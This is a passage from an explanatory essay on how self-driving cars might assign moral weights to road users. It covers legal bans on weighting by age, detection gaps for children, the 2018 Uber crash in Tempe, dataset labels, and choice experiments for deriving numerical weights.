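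The German bans on personal characteristics apply only when the car cannot avoid the harm, so it may still keep well clear of a child or a wheelchair user in ordinary traffic. The entry about not stopping across a dropped kerb, which the wheelchair user in the earlier example proposed, therefore stays in the catalogue under every column of the table. Many entries need to be split so that the version for ordinary driving can be kept and the version for unavoidable collisions deleted.

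Splitting an entry requires a boundary between managing risk and facing a dilemma, which Bonnefon and colleagues warn may be hard to pinpoint. Suppose the planner classifies a collision as unavoidable once every path carries at least a 90% chance of one, and only then reduces a child's weight from 1.5 to 1. At 89%, the child still has extra weight, although the danger to everyone is practically the same. A court could well regard that as the weighting the law forbids. It would be safer to switch off such weights earlier, as soon as every path puts somebody's life at serious risk. Most of the benefit of extra caution comes before that point, when the car can still slow down.

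### Counting people

Even if the panel struck out every entry about the number of people, the car would still count people, because its cost formula adds up risk over all road users. Two pedestrians weigh twice as much as one in the same danger. The formula itself therefore needs approval.

The Ethics Commission came close to approving this kind of counting. It began with a 2006 ruling by Germany's constitutional court that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims. The Commission argued that programming a car is different because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. If the program reduces the risk to every road user equally, then adopting it is in the interest even of the person the car eventually hits. The Commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

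Yet the same report does not conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It says the answer may differ when several people are already in imminent danger, where saving as many as possible seems reasonable, but the panel could not agree and called for further study.

The condition that everyone benefits *equally* is hard to meet. Someone who cycles home alone from a night shift will be in the smaller group in nearly every choice, while a bus passenger will usually be in the larger one. Choosing by the number of people might still leave both safer than they are among human drivers. That is a weaker condition than the Ethics Commission's, but a panel could realistically defend it.

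Another option is to compare each person's claim to safety separately, without combining the claims of a group, as *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020), the first account of the Ethical Valence Theory, does. This avoids offsetting victims, but a serious injury to each of five people then counts no more than the same injury to one, which many people will find harder to accept than adding up their claims.

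### How age comes back

Other entries in the catalogue can still reflect age after the word "age" is struck out. A rule discriminates directly when it treats people worse because of a protected characteristic, and indirectly when it looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification.

One entry might give extra weight to anyone who walks slowly, and another to anyone under 1.3 metres tall. Both features correlate with age. To decide which entry to strike out, the panel can ask whether it would keep each feature if it did not correlate with age. It would keep slow walking, because slow walkers of any age have trouble getting out of the way. It would probably drop height, which is there only to pick out children and also includes short adults.

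Evans and colleagues read rule 9 as leaving few usable categories except types of road user, such as cyclists and pedestrians, and suggest that categories based on relative vulnerability might comply. That works if vulnerability means not being enclosed in a vehicle, which depends on how a person is travelling. But a category based on physical frailty, such as brittle bones, would distinguish people by "physical constitution", which rule 9 explicitly forbids.

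Age can also enter the calculation through the harm estimate. Older people suffer worse injuries in the same impact, so a more accurate formula would include age. Suppose a car must steer towards one of two pedestrians, with a 50% chance of hitting him in either case. The formula predicts a harm of 0.6 for a man of 75 and 0.4 for a man of 30. The expected harms are 0.30 and 0.20, so the car steers towards the younger man, even though both have a moral weight of 1. Rule 9 forbids "any distinction", which seems to cover this case. The German law forbids a "weighting", and a manufacturer could argue that a prediction of injury isn't one. Even if that argument succeeded, the car would still have steered towards the younger man because of his age. Geisslinger and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving age out of their harm formula, which made it somewhat less accurate.

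A ban can also go too far: if a panel forbade the system to distinguish children from adults anywhere, the car could become worse at detecting children. Hölzer points out that small bodies are harder for sensors to detect, and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. To correct this, engineers have to label categories of people in the data so the software learns to recognise them. The ban should therefore apply to how the car chooses between people and still allow engineers to label them.

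### Extra care for children

The British draft singles out children for consideration, although favouring them appears to breach a ban on distinguishing between people by personal characteristics. The conflict is smaller than it appears, because slowing down near a child need not imply that the child's life is worth more. Bonnefon and colleagues justify slowing down on the grounds that young children may behave unpredictably.

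The prediction step can handle much of this. If the software allows for more ways a child might move, more of the predicted paths cross the car's, so the calculated risk rises and the car slows down without using a moral weight. The same method covers a drunk adult or anyone else who moves erratically. An entry for children should contain only what the prediction and harm estimates don't already cover, which may be nothing.

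Bonnefon and colleagues set three conditions for giving extra protection to groups that need it. The car must detect the group reliably. The group must suffer a high share of harm for the time it spends on the road. And the protection must not raise the total harm to any other category above its current level. If cyclists account for 4% of the hours people spend on the road but 10% of the deaths, their share of deaths is 2.5 times their share of road time, which gives them a good claim to extra protection.

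The third condition is less restrictive than it first appears. If self-driving cars reduce injuries to their occupants, designers can give up some of that improvement to protect cyclists without leaving occupants worse off than they are today.

Bonnefon and colleagues argue that this would correct an existing inequality rather than value cyclists' safety more highly. But a weight of 2 makes the planner count a cyclist's injury twice, so their description is accurate only if the weight falls as the inequality shrinks. The entry should therefore record the figures used to set the weight, so that a later panel knows when to lower it.

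### Helmets and blame

Evans and colleagues discuss the helmet problem, which comes from the engineer Noah Goodall. A car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If it minimises harm, it hits the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Riders then have a reason not to wear helmets, and the roads become more dangerous. If it spares the rider with the helmet, the other rider is punished for breaking the rules and may die.

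A car will so rarely have to choose which of two motorcyclists to hit that nobody would stop wearing a helmet because of it. The incentive to go without one could be stronger in everyday driving, where riders might notice that cars gave them more room if they were bareheaded. Hitting the rider with the helmet would be unfair however rarely it happened, since even one person hit for being careful has a serious complaint.

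None of the rules clearly covers helmets, so the decision is an ethical one. Evans and colleagues think it may be wise to leave helmets out of consideration, even though they clearly affect the likely injury. They also suggest that surveys of public acceptance could settle the question, but even with public support, the car would still be penalising people for riding without a helmet. Leaving helmets out is the better choice, though it can lead to more harm overall. Suppose a car must hit one of two riders, and the predicted harm is 0.4 for the one with a helmet and 0.6 for the one without. Over many such crashes, a car that ignores helmets will cause an average harm of 0.5, compared with 0.4 if it always hit the helmeted rider. The panel should record that it accepted this additional harm.

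Blame for the danger is a more defensible candidate, and rule 9 partly supports it by protecting people who were not involved in creating the danger. In the boulder scenario that Milford and colleagues put to their experts, a car that followed rule 9 would not mount the pavement to save its occupant. The Ethics Commission also holds that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their own life for others, but this principle does not override the protection of bystanders.

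A general entry that gives less weight to whoever caused the danger would work badly. A five-year-old who runs after a ball has caused the danger without being to blame for it. To excuse the child, the car would have to estimate the child's age, which is a forbidden characteristic. Hölzer thinks it ethically questionable to weigh the lives of people who obeyed the law against those whose unlawful behaviour created the danger. Braking hard and staying in lane avoids most of these problems, because it does not move the risk onto a bystander or require the car to assess anyone's guilt.

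### Whether age should count at all

Hölzer's article reviews a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who find moral theory divided on age. Kantian ethics forbids distinguishing between people by personal features, whereas a utilitarian would spare the young because they have more life ahead of them. Public opinion is no clearer. There is a well-known preference for sparing the young, but when one study offered equal treatment as an option, most participants chose it. Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights as a tie-breaker, and these favour equality because most jurisdictions ban age discrimination.

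Hölzer replies that human rights may only restate a conclusion of Kantian ethics. This seems right philosophically, but it matters less to a panel, which needs a standard that people with different moral theories already accept, whether or not it contains a new argument.

The utilitarian case for sparing the young over the old also implies sparing the healthy over the sick, which few of its supporters want. If weights depend on remaining years of life, a woman of 30 with a serious heart condition should have a lower weight than a healthy woman of 45.

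The fair innings argument for favouring the young is harder to answer. Its defenders can say that age is unlike sex or race because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. A rule that favours the young would then treat people equally over a whole lifetime, because it would favour each person when young and disadvantage them when old. This resembles the Ethics Commission's argument for reducing the number of victims. But the fair innings argument fails for people who are already old when the rule begins, such as a man of 75, who would be disadvantaged without ever having benefited.

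There is also a practical reason to exclude age. Hölzer notes that current systems cannot reliably detect it, so a car would sometimes apply an age entry to the wrong person. This reason is enough to keep age out of crash decisions for now, but it will weaken as sensors improve, so it shouldn't be the only one on record.

The strongest argument against strict equality is that some road users are more vulnerable than others. A car that leaves the same gap for a fit adult and for a woman with a walking frame exposes her to more danger. In ordinary traffic, cars should therefore give vulnerable people more room. This delays other people by a few seconds or slightly raises their risk, spread over many trips, and most of them will need the same consideration at some point in their lives.

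In an unavoidable crash, all the harm falls on one person, whom the car would have chosen because he was healthy or middle-aged. He could reasonably object to his good health counting against him, and his better chance of survival is a poor justification if he dies. Strict equality is the better rule for such crashes, and German law requires it. Someone who accepts the fair innings argument for favouring younger people will still disagree, and the catalogue should record that objection beside the deleted entry.

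## Drawing the boundaries between categories

An entry that gives children extra weight can't be applied until somebody decides who counts as a child. The law can go by date of birth, but a car has to classify a person at the kerb from what its sensors detect, within a fraction of a second. That person may be wearing a winter coat and half hidden by a parked van.

A sample ranking from Evans and colleagues gives an idea of how much can depend on where a category ends. It uses two features, age and whether someone is on foot or in a vehicle:

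| Rank | Road user |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian aged 0 to 18 |
| 2 | Pedestrian aged 65 or over |
| 3 | Vehicle passenger aged 0 to 18 |
| 4 | Vehicle passenger aged 65 or over |
| 5 | Pedestrian aged 18 to 65 |
| 6 | Vehicle passenger aged 18 to 65 |

In the ranking by Evans and colleagues, a pedestrian drops from first place to fifth on her 18th birthday and climbs to second on her 65th, though nothing happens to her on either day that could justify the change. They offer the ranking only as an illustration, and German law would forbid using it in an unavoidable collision, but any catalogue with age bands has the same problem in ordinary driving.

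The word "child" is vague, so better sensors would not settle where the category ends. A boy of five is a child and a man of 30 is not, but it would be unclear whether a pedestrian aged 15 years and two months is a child even if the car could measure that age exactly. The panel has to choose a cutoff age, and a slightly different one would be just as reasonable.

People agree on the clear cases. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) had two people independently label pedestrians in street photographs as children or adults. Their agreement was between 0.83 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the researchers used only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing blocking them from view, and nobody compared the labels with the pedestrians' real ages. The result is therefore weak evidence about harder cases, such as a tall girl of 14 on the far side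 of a junction.

### When a cyclist gets off

Some people change category during a journey. A cyclist who dismounts and pushes the bicycle over a crossing becomes a pedestrian under the definitions in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016). Cityscapes is a collection of street images that researchers use to train and test perception software. Its instructions define a "person" as a human who would mainly use their legs to move, including anyone pushing a bicycle or standing next to one with both legs on the same side of it. Someone with a leg on each side is a "rider".

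Whether this matters depends on what the software uses the label for. The harm estimate changes little, since neither a cyclist nor a pedestrian has bodywork for protection. The moral weight shouldn't change much either, because the reasons given in the sample entry for cyclists, that the car brings most of the danger and the cyclist gains nothing from its trip, still hold when the cyclist is walking. But the predicted path changes a great deal, because cyclists mostly ride along the road and people pushing bicycles often walk across it.

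### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed how the car's software had labelled her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
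| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the changes of label did so much damage because the software ignored an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. It used those positions, along with a likely goal based on the label, to predict the object's path. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. As a result, the software kept discarding the evidence that Herzberg was walking steadily across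 the road.

Labelling her correctly might not have been enough. KPBS (2019) quotes the investigators as finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, although it could predict that they would cross if it had measured their speed and labelled them as pedestrians continuously.

When the software finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to prevent false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph. The human operator, whose job was to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone. The unstable label was one of several causes, but it came first, and because of it the car lost time it could have used to brake. The car was about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, and a rough calculation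 suggests that it could have stopped in about 140 feet without exceeding Uber's own braking limits.

A catalogue would not have saved her, because the planner multiplies the moral weight by the probability of a collision. For most of those five seconds the software predicted no collision, so the result would have been zero even with a weight of 200.

The crash shows how a catalogue could go wrong in the same way. If each label had its own weight, Herzberg's weight would have changed every time her label did. As an "other" object, she might have had no weight at all unless the panel had written an entry for things the car cannot identify. The weight should therefore belong to the tracked object and change only when the evidence for a new label has lasted. After the crash, Uber made a similar change to its path prediction so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed.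 According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Keeping a label for longer also makes the car slower to correct a wrong first guess. When a cyclist actually gets off the bike, the car keeps the "cyclist" label for a moment too long.

### What driving datasets label

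A car can learn a category only if somebody has labelled enough examples of it. This table covers two of the datasets researchers use most. The numbers come from the *data card nuScenes*, which lists the labels in nuScenes, a large collection of lidar and camera recordings.

| Category a catalogue might need | Cityscapes label | nuScenes label (number) | Standard nuScenes test |
|---|---|---|---|
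| Adult | Person | Adult (208,240) | Pedestrian |
| Child | Person | Child (2,066) | Pedestrian |
| Road worker | Person | Construction worker (9,161) | Pedestrian |
| Wheelchair user | Rider | Wheelchair (503) | Left out |
| Pram | Movable object | Stroller (1,072) | Left out |
| Guide dog | Movable object | Animal (787) | Left out |

Cityscapes puts wheelchair users in the same category as motorcyclists and people in convertibles, because all of them rely on a device to move. This grouping is sensible for describing motion, but it would be a strange basis for a moral weight, because a single entry for riders would cover motorcyclists and wheelchair users, who have very different chances of getting out of the way.

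The nuScenes labels are closer to what a catalogue needs, but there are about 100 adult labels for every child label and 400 for every wheelchair label. Each label marks one object at one moment, so the 503 wheelchair labels come from far fewer than 503 people. The standard test for nuScenes puts children and road workers in the same class as adults, so a detector can get an excellent score for pedestrians without distinguishing any children from adults.

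Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, tested detectors on each nuScenes label separately. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or gives them the wrong label. A well-known lidar-only detector scored 81.2 for adults and 0.1 for children. The researchers' own system, which combines lidar with a strong camera detector, scored 89.2 for adults and 32.1 for children.

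Many of the remaining mistakes were between similar categories. When the researchers stopped penalising their system for calling another kind of pedestrian a child, its score for children rose from 32.1 to 44.7. According to an earlier paper from the same project, *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022), likely reasons include that police officers and construction workers look much like other adults, and that children and prams usually have an adult beside them.

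Ma and colleagues argue that mistaking a child for an adult is much better than missing the child. That is clearly right for a car without a catalogue, but with one, the mistake also removes the extra weight the catalogue gives the child. The problem is worse at a distance, where the combined system's score for children fell from 37.0 within 30 metres to 1.5 beyond that, compared with 63.9 for adults. A car at 30 mph covers 30 metres in a little over two seconds, so an entry meant to make the car slow down early for children would take effect late, at least with this system.

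A guide dog matters mainly as a sign that the person holding the harness may not see the car coming. Neither dataset has a category for that pair. ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, has described a labelling scheme in which annotators can also mark relations between objects, such as a pedestrian and a bicycle. That would suit a catalogue better than a longer list of separate categories. "Person with a guide dog", "adult with a pram" and "person pushing a bicycle" could then be relations between things that the car already detects. The software would still have to recognise these objects when they appear separately, such as a pram that has rolled away from its owner.

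### Whom detectors miss

A car cannot apply any weight to someone it doesn't detect. Li and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on more than 8,000 street images and counted how often each one missed a person.

| Group | Missed overall | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | 37.72% |
| Children | 43.89% | 63.20% |
| Light-skinned people | 30.15% | 47.17% |
| Dark-skinned people | 29.71% | 44.01% |

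All eight detectors missed children more often than adults. Even the detector that missed the fewest adults, about 5%, still missed 27% of the children, while the one that missed the most adults, 45%, missed 61% of the children. Li and colleagues suspect this is partly because children take up less of the image, and the detectors tended to miss small figures.

On average, the detectors' miss rates did not differ significantly by skin tone. Three of the eight missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by two to four percentage points, but *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites other work in which detectors missed people with darker skin more often. The evidence on children is consistent, but the results for skin tone are mixed and probably depend on the detector and the images.

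These are miss rates for single photographs. A real car gets many images a second and usually has lidar or radar too, so it will eventually detect most of the children that these programs missed. But the delay matters when a child is stepping off the kerb. Only better detection can fix this, because even if a panel raises the weight for children, the weight has no effect until the car detects the child.

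A category can affect a car's behaviour even if the catalogue has no entry for it. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose language models, which some developers hope to use for driving decisions. They used an image-reading model to describe real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, and kept 3,157 descriptions after checking them by hand. They then added a personal characteristic to each description and asked the language models whether the car should stop. One small model, Qwen-3, recommended stopping for 92% of pedestrians whose sex was not mentioned, 61% of women and only 10% of people described as paralysed. The last figure may be low partly because the model misinterpreted the description to mean that the person would not step into the road. The other three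 models recommended stopping nearly every time for most groups.

Yoldas and colleagues also tested models that work from images. They asked each model to guess the pedestrian's characteristics and, separately, whether to stop. The answers about stopping varied with the guessed skin tone, among other things. The researchers point out that this is a difference between people the model classifies into different groups, whether or not the classifications are correct. A catalogue's weight for children would likewise apply to everyone the software classifies as a child, including some short adults.

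### Counting frailty twice

A visible feature can stand for several moral attributes, as Gros and colleagues found with age. The planner can also use that feature at several points in its calculation. In an invented example, a car is approaching two pedestrians on a narrow street, a woman of 80 and a man of 30, and the panel has given old pedestrians a weight of 2 because they are frail.

| | Woman of 80 | Man of 30 | Why they differ |
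|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a collision | 3% | 2% | She takes longer to get clear |
| Harm if hit | 0.6 | 0.3 | Her bones break more easily |
| Moral weight | 2 | 1 | The panel considers her frail |
| Weighted risk | 0.036 | 0.006 | |

The panel meant the car to treat her risk as twice as important as his, but her weighted risk is six times his. With equal weights, it would still be three times his. The panel can catch this by asking the engineers to set every weight to 1 and report how much extra room the car already leaves. If that is enough room, the panel doesn't need to add a weight for frailty.

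A reason unrelated to injury could still justify a weight for old people. Evans and colleagues mention that some cultures value the elderly for their wisdom, while others put youth first. Neither view affects the collision probability or the harm estimate, so a weight based on either would not count anything twice, although it might well be illegal.

Double counting can also arise later. The harm formula that Evans and colleagues use omits age, though they note that age affects how badly a pedestrian is hurt. The high rank they give old pedestrians is therefore the only allowance for age. If an engineer added age to make the harm formula more accurate, the car would count age twice even though the catalogue had not changed. Whoever changes the harm formula should also reread every entry whose reason mentions injury.

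### How many kinds of animal

Savulescu and colleagues report that the strongest of the nine preferences in the Moral Machine survey was for sparing humans over animals. That is enough to rank people above animals for most purposes, but it leaves open whether a catalogue should treat a horse, a dog and a pigeon alike.

Some differences between animals don't need to affect their moral weight because they are counted elsewhere. Hitting a horse can kill the people in the car and hitting a pigeon almost never does, but that difference belongs in the estimate of harm to the occupants. A ridden horse has a person on its back, whose safety already counts, and a guide dog is covered by the entry for its handler. The animal's weight then only has to reflect its own claim not to be hurt. Most people would give a dog more weight than a pigeon, but few would want a separate weight for every breed.

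Two groups of animals are probably enough for a first catalogue: one for dogs, deer and other mammals of about that size or larger, and one for smaller animals. The first group roughly fits the German ethics commission's phrase "highly developed animals", although it leaves out cats, which arguably fit the phrase too. A finer division would need far better data. Animals account for only 0.07% of the labels in nuScenes, and in Cityscapes they share a label with rubbish bins and luggage.

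Savulescu and colleagues warn that later generations may see our preference for humans over animals as a prejudice. Whether or not the panel agrees, it can record why it chose its numbers so that a later panel can revise them.

### What to do near an edge

Suppose the catalogue gives children a weight of 2 and adults a weight of 1, and the perception software reports a probability *p* that a pedestrian is a child. Under the simplest rule, winner takes all, the car uses the weight of the most likely category. If a passing shadow raises *p* from 0.45 to 0.55, the weight jumps from 1 to 2, although the evidence has hardly changed.

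Alternatively, the car can average the weights over the probabilities:

weight = 2 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

The same change in *p* now moves the weight from 1.45 to 1.55. The table compares these rules with a single entry for all pedestrians and with a cautious default that uses the child's weight whenever *p* is at least 0.1. The single entry's weight of 1.2 is an arbitrary compromise.

| Rule | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.45 | *p* = 0.55 |
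|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1.05 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| Single entry | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Cautious default | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the probabilities are right, 100 pedestrians for whom *p* is 0.45 include 45 children and 55 adults. If everyone's age were known, their total weight would be 145. Averaging also gives 145, while winner takes all gives 100 because it treats all 45 children as adults.

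The car's *choice* can still change suddenly, because it has to take one path or the other. In the earlier example, with a 2% risk to a cyclist and a 3% risk to an occupant, the choice changed at a weight of 1.5. If this pedestrian replaces the cyclist, the weight passes 1.5 at *p* = 0.5 under both rules. With averaging, though, the two paths have equal weighted risks at that point, so a small error in *p* can add only a little weighted risk. If the occupant's risk is 2.2% instead, the choice changes at a weight of 1.1. At *p* = 0.45, the average weight of 1.45 is well above that threshold, so the car protects the pedestrian under averaging but still protects the occupant under winner takes all.

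If the harm estimate also differs between children and adults, the planner should calculate the weighted risk for each category and then average the results, because averaging the weight and the harm separately gives a slightly different answer.

The main drawback of averaging is that it needs trustworthy probabilities. Among pedestrians the software rates as 70% likely to be children, about 70% should be children. Detector scores do not automatically meet this standard, and Ma and colleagues had to adjust the scores from their camera and lidar detectors before combining them, which raised average precision by 2.3 points across all categories. Because the data contain few children, the probabilities for children are hard to check, and if they are too low, every child gets too little weight. Averaging also makes decisions harder to explain to a court, because the car may have used a weight,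 such as 1.47, that matches no entry in the catalogue.

Averaging deals with uncertainty, which is different from vagueness. A probability of 0.5 that someone is a child might mean that the car has a poor view of someone who is either six or 40, or a perfect view of a boy of 15. For the boy, a better answer is graded membership, where the weight changes gradually with age. It could stay at 2 up to the age of 12 and then fall in a straight line to 1 at 18, so that a 15-year-old has a weight of 1.5 and no birthday changes it by more than about 0.17. However, the panel then has to defend a whole curve instead of one cut-off, and the car has to estimate age in years, which it does even less reliably than it tells children from adults.

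Having fewer categories avoids much of this work. If cyclists and pedestrians share an entry, nobody's weight in the catalogue changes when they get off a bicycle. But the catalogue can then no longer treat people differently where there is a good reason to. A single entry for everyone on foot or on wheels would lose the rule about not blocking a dropped kerb that a wheelchair user needs. One compromise is to arrange the categories in levels, as Ma and colleagues do when they train a detector to label the same figure as a child, a pedestrian and an object. A car that could not tell whether someone was a child would then use the entry for pedestrians.

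The cautious default protects children who are hard for the software to recognise, but it gives many adults the same weight. If nearly everyone on the pavement has a weight of 2, the car no longer favours children over other pedestrians and only shifts risk towards its occupants. The rule also creates a sharp boundary of its own, because the weight jumps from 1 to 2 at *p* = 0.1. When the car must choose between two pedestrians, raising the weight of one can increase the risk to the other.

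Caution makes most sense for objects that the car cannot identify. The catalogue could treat an unknown object moving into the road as a person until the car has good evidence that it isn't one. The car would then sometimes brake for a plastic bag, the kind of false alarm that Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent. Braking for a bag on a residential street delays the car by a few seconds, but on a motorway with a lorry close behind, it could cause a crash. The entry for unknown objects therefore needs a condition about speed and following traffic.

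## Giving the entries numerical weights

The weights in the examples so far, such as 2 for a cyclist or a child, were only illustrations. To set real weights, a panel could ask experts to rank the categories, observe whom people spare in a driving simulator, or run a choice experiment, which infers weights from people's choices between options that differ in several ways.

Ranking is easy but gives the planner too little information. Most of the experts who ranked a cyclist, a policymaker and a passenger for Suryana and colleagues put the cyclist first and the passenger last. If a panel gives the ranks 3, 2 and 1 points, the cyclist counts three times as much as the passenger, but with 10, 9 and 8 points the cyclist counts only 1.25 times as much. The experts' answers are consistent with both scales, because nobody asked them how *much* more the cyclist mattered. A planner can use a ranking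 to choose which rule to apply first, but not to decide how much risk to an occupant is worth accepting to spare a cyclist.

### How choices become numbers

Simulator studies and choice experiments usually get their numerical weights from the logit model. Transport researchers also use it to study everyday decisions. For example, *Virtual Immersive Reality based Analysis of Behavioral Responses* (2019) applies it to whether travellers choose a connected autonomous vehicle.

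The model gives every option a score, called its utility, which is a weighted sum of the option's features plus a random term:

utility = (coefficient 1 × feature 1) + (coefficient 2 × feature 2) + … + random term

The random term stands for everything the researchers did not measure, including moods and misread questions. The model assumes that people pick the option with the higher utility, but because of the random term it can only predict how likely each choice is. Under the standard assumption about how the random term varies, the odds depend only on the difference between the two weighted sums:

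odds of choosing A over B = e^(sum for A − sum for B), where e is about 2.718

| Difference | Odds for A | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |

Researchers know the choices but not the coefficients, so they use software to search for the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences in utility matter, since adding 5 to the utility of every option would leave the odds unchanged.

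### One number for each kind of road user

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to fit a value-of-life scale, with a single number for each kind of road user, in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*. Their 105 participants wore headsets and sat in a virtual car on a suburban road. Obstacles appeared out of fog in both lanes, or sometimes in only one, and participants had either four seconds or one second to choose a lane. The obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups.

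When participants had four seconds to decide, a boy scored 2.76 and a man 2.12. The difference of 0.64 gives odds of 1.9 to 1, or a 65.5% chance that a participant would spare the boy rather than the man. The scale correctly predicted 91.6% of choices. A model with a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs correctly predicted 89.3%, so a single scale seemed to be enough.

That success is only weak evidence that the scale can make the fine distinctions a catalogue would need. A much cruder scale, with only five values (empty lane, object, animal, person and group), predicted 91.2% of choices, so most of the accuracy came from easy questions, such as whether to hit a person or an object. Each pair had only about six answers, too few to check the harder questions. For example, the original scale ranked men slightly above women, but participants hit the man in four of the five trials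 that paired a man with a woman. Sütfeld and colleagues had also excluded three people who went against the model in more than half of their trials, which must have raised the accuracy a little.

Another problem with the simulator is that participants may not believe a collision would kill anyone. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) reports a related experiment in which 189 people drove towards different numbers of virtual pedestrians. Nearly all spared the larger group, and when the choice was between one adult and two, only seven drove at the two. But some participants said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone. One had driven into a group rather than off a cliff because he expected only to injure the people.

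He was combining a harm estimate with a moral judgement, and a value-of-life scale cannot separate the two. If participants spare a child partly because they think a child is more likely to die, using that number as a moral weight would count the child's fragility twice.

### The choice experiment of December 2025

A choice experiment can reduce this problem by stating the harm in the question. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed one so far for self-driving cars in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus and analysed the answers of 87, excluding two who failed checks for attention and consistency.

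Each participant answered 24 questions, drawn at random from a set of 30. Each question described two actions the car could take, in a table of six attributes, and participants could also choose neither. The attributes were mostly the ones an earlier campus sample had rated most relevant, and each had four levels. Both actions led to a severe injury or a death in the 12 questions classed as critical, and to a minor injury or none in the 18 classed as non-critical. The researchers fitted a separate logit model to each type of question.

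These are the coefficients for critical situations. A lower number means that participants were less willing to choose an action with that outcome.

| Attribute | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | Severe injury 0.455, fatality −0.697 |
| Psychological harm | Moderate distress −0.99, severe trauma −1.54 |
| Victim's responsibility for the danger | Full 0, partial −1.40, none −1.89, pushed into the road −1.47 |
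| Fair innings (victim's age) | 80 or over 0, 50 to 70 −0.33, 20 to 49 −1.77, child −1.30 |
| Legality of the car's action | Legal 0, minor breach −1.71, moderate −1.24, severe −1.87 |
| Environmental harm | Minimal 0, low 0.49, moderate −0.41, high −0.60 |

Only differences between the numbers matter, so the positive number for severe injury doesn't mean that participants liked injuries. It exceeds the number for fatality by 0.455 − (−0.697) = 1.152, and e^1.152 is about 3.2. If two actions are otherwise alike, the odds under the model are therefore about 3.2 to 1 in favour of the one that causes severe injury over the one that kills.

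The figure of 3.2 describes how often people would choose the injury, not how many times worse a death is. It also implies that about 24% of participants would choose the death even though nothing is gained by it. That is hard to believe, so the coefficients probably understate how strongly people wanted to avoid a death.

This becomes more serious when harm is compared with legality. Suppose a car can either stay within the law and kill someone, or commit a minor breach by briefly entering a bus lane and severely injure the same person.

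- Staying within the law: −0.697 + 0 = −0.697
- Entering the bus lane: 0.455 − 1.71 = −1.255

Under the model, the odds are about 1.7 to 1 in favour of the death. Hardly any participant can have meant this. When Gros and colleagues asked which attributes a car should always consider, everyone chose physical harm and only 13% chose legality. Another 21% thought legality should *never* count. If a panel copied the coefficients into a catalogue, cars would still be instructed to accept the death rather than enter the bus lane.

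### Why the coefficients are unreliable

The researchers estimated the critical model's 23 coefficients from 837 answers, but the answers were all to the same 12 questions. When two attributes tend to change together across so few questions, the researchers cannot tell which of them affected people's choices. For example, if the illegal action was usually also the one that traumatised somebody, a model with part of the penalty moved from trauma to legality could fit the answers nearly as well.

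Gros and colleagues found this problem throughout their results. Thirteen pairs of coefficients in the critical model and 30 in the non-critical model had correlations above 0.8 in size, where 1 would mean that the data could not separate them at all. This was partly because the critical questions always combined severe physical harm with at least moderate psychological harm, a sensible choice because people in a pilot study had found it odd that a victim could be dying without much distress. A larger and more varied set of questions would solve the problem, but more participants would not.

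The same weakness may explain an odd result for age. The model penalised harming someone aged 20 to 49 more than harming a child (−1.77 against −1.30), which gives odds of 1.6 to 1 in favour of sparing the adult. This is probably noise, because the uncertainty in both numbers is larger than the gap between them and the order is reversed in the non-critical model. German law would not allow either number to be used in an unavoidable crash, but other coefficients may have similar errors that are harder to notice, because nobody has a strong expectation about the weight of something like moderate damage to the environment.

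On average, the researchers' models predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had first simplified each model to about 14 coefficients, so the figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the 23 coefficients above.

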